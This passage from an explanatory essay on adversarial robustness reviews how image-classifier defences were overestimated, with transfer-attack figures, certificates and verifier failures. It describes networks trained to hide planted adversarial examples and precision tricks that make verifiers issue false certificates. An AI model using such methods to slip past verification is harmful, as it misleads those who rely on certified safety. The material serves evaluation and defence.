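Researchers have long overestimated the robustness of defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on gradients that hid adversarial examples. A later study broke all thirteen defences it examined from 2018 to 2020. Hyperprior's collapse in 2025 follows the same pattern. For two defences from 2026, their own developers found signs of the problem.

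One is the reinforcement-learning network of Zou and colleagues. Their transfer test on CIFAR-10 also covered a version that added adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of both networks on adversarial examples from different sources:

| Source of the examples | Reinforcement learning | With adversarial training added |
|---|---|---|
| The tested network itself | 48.84% | 46.91% |
| An ordinary network | 8.29% | 30.88% |
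| An ordinary network with adversarial training | 7.92% | 22.56% |

Zou and colleagues present the combined version as a solution to the transfer problem. It does much better than reinforcement learning alone, but its accuracy on examples from another network is still less than half its accuracy on examples made with its own gradients. The ℓ2 limit in this test was 7, fourteen times the standard 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A thorough attack with a limit this large should fool almost any network, so an accuracy near 50 percent was a sign that the attack may have been missing adversarial examples.

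Under AutoAttack, reinforcement learning alone offered almost no benefit. The network trained this way had 16.71 percent accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 15.42 percent for the ordinary network. Against Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, the accuracies were 11.96 and 11.6 percent, respectively.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the classifier kept 76.63 percent accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for random models that averages each gradient over 20 random draws. They compare this with 71.29 percent for the best earlier random defence.

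But adversarial examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 network lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 70.59 percent, so the direct attack had missed many adversarial examples despite having full access to the model. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower the figure further. Counting an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under both attacks would give an accuracy of at most 70.59 percent, and probably lower. The claimed lead over the earlier defence is therefore uncertain, although that defence might also do worse under a transfer attack.

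Habibi and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which left 81.81 percent. It was weaker than the gradient attack, which they take as a sign that the gradients are informative. The transfer result limits that conclusion, because a gradient attack can do better than random search and still miss many adversarial examples.

### What a certificate adds

A certificate proves that no allowed change to a particular input can fool the model, so the share of inputs with certificates is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Programs called verifiers produce certificates by calculating the range of scores the network could give anywhere in the feasible set. If the range is too wide to settle the question, many verifiers split the problem into smaller cases. In the example with 100 images, suppose a verifier certifies 45 of the 60 on which the attack failed. Robust accuracy is then between 45 and 60 percent,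 and 15 images remain undecided.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show in *SoundnessBench* that even a very thorough attack can miss many adversarial examples. They trained 26 small networks, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers, to misclassify chosen points by a tiny margin while resisting PGD everywhere else. Of the 260 chosen points, 206 were found by neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each.

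Zhou and colleagues trained networks to hide adversarial examples. In one network with 25 input features and ε = 0.5, the planted examples were on average only 0.00026 from a correctly classified point. If the misclassified region were a cube reaching that far in each direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the feasible set, and random starts would have no realistic chance of landing in it. Because the networks were trained for this purpose, the result doesn't indicate how common such regions are in ordinary networks.

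The planted points also exposed false certificates. A 2023 version of the verifier Marabou certified 29 of 30 inputs in three networks, although every one had a known adversarial example. Two other verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, wrongly certified all nine such inputs in another network when run in one of their two modes. Both used a library that mishandled some layers that average neighbouring values, and its developers have since fixed the error. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the competition included tasks of this kind.

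A verifier without such bugs may still certify a slightly different calculation from the one people run. Computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) used such differences to build networks that misbehave only at certain precisions or with certain orders of calculation. The verifier MIPVerify gave unsound results for four of the five attacks tested, which included an earlier attack of the same kind.
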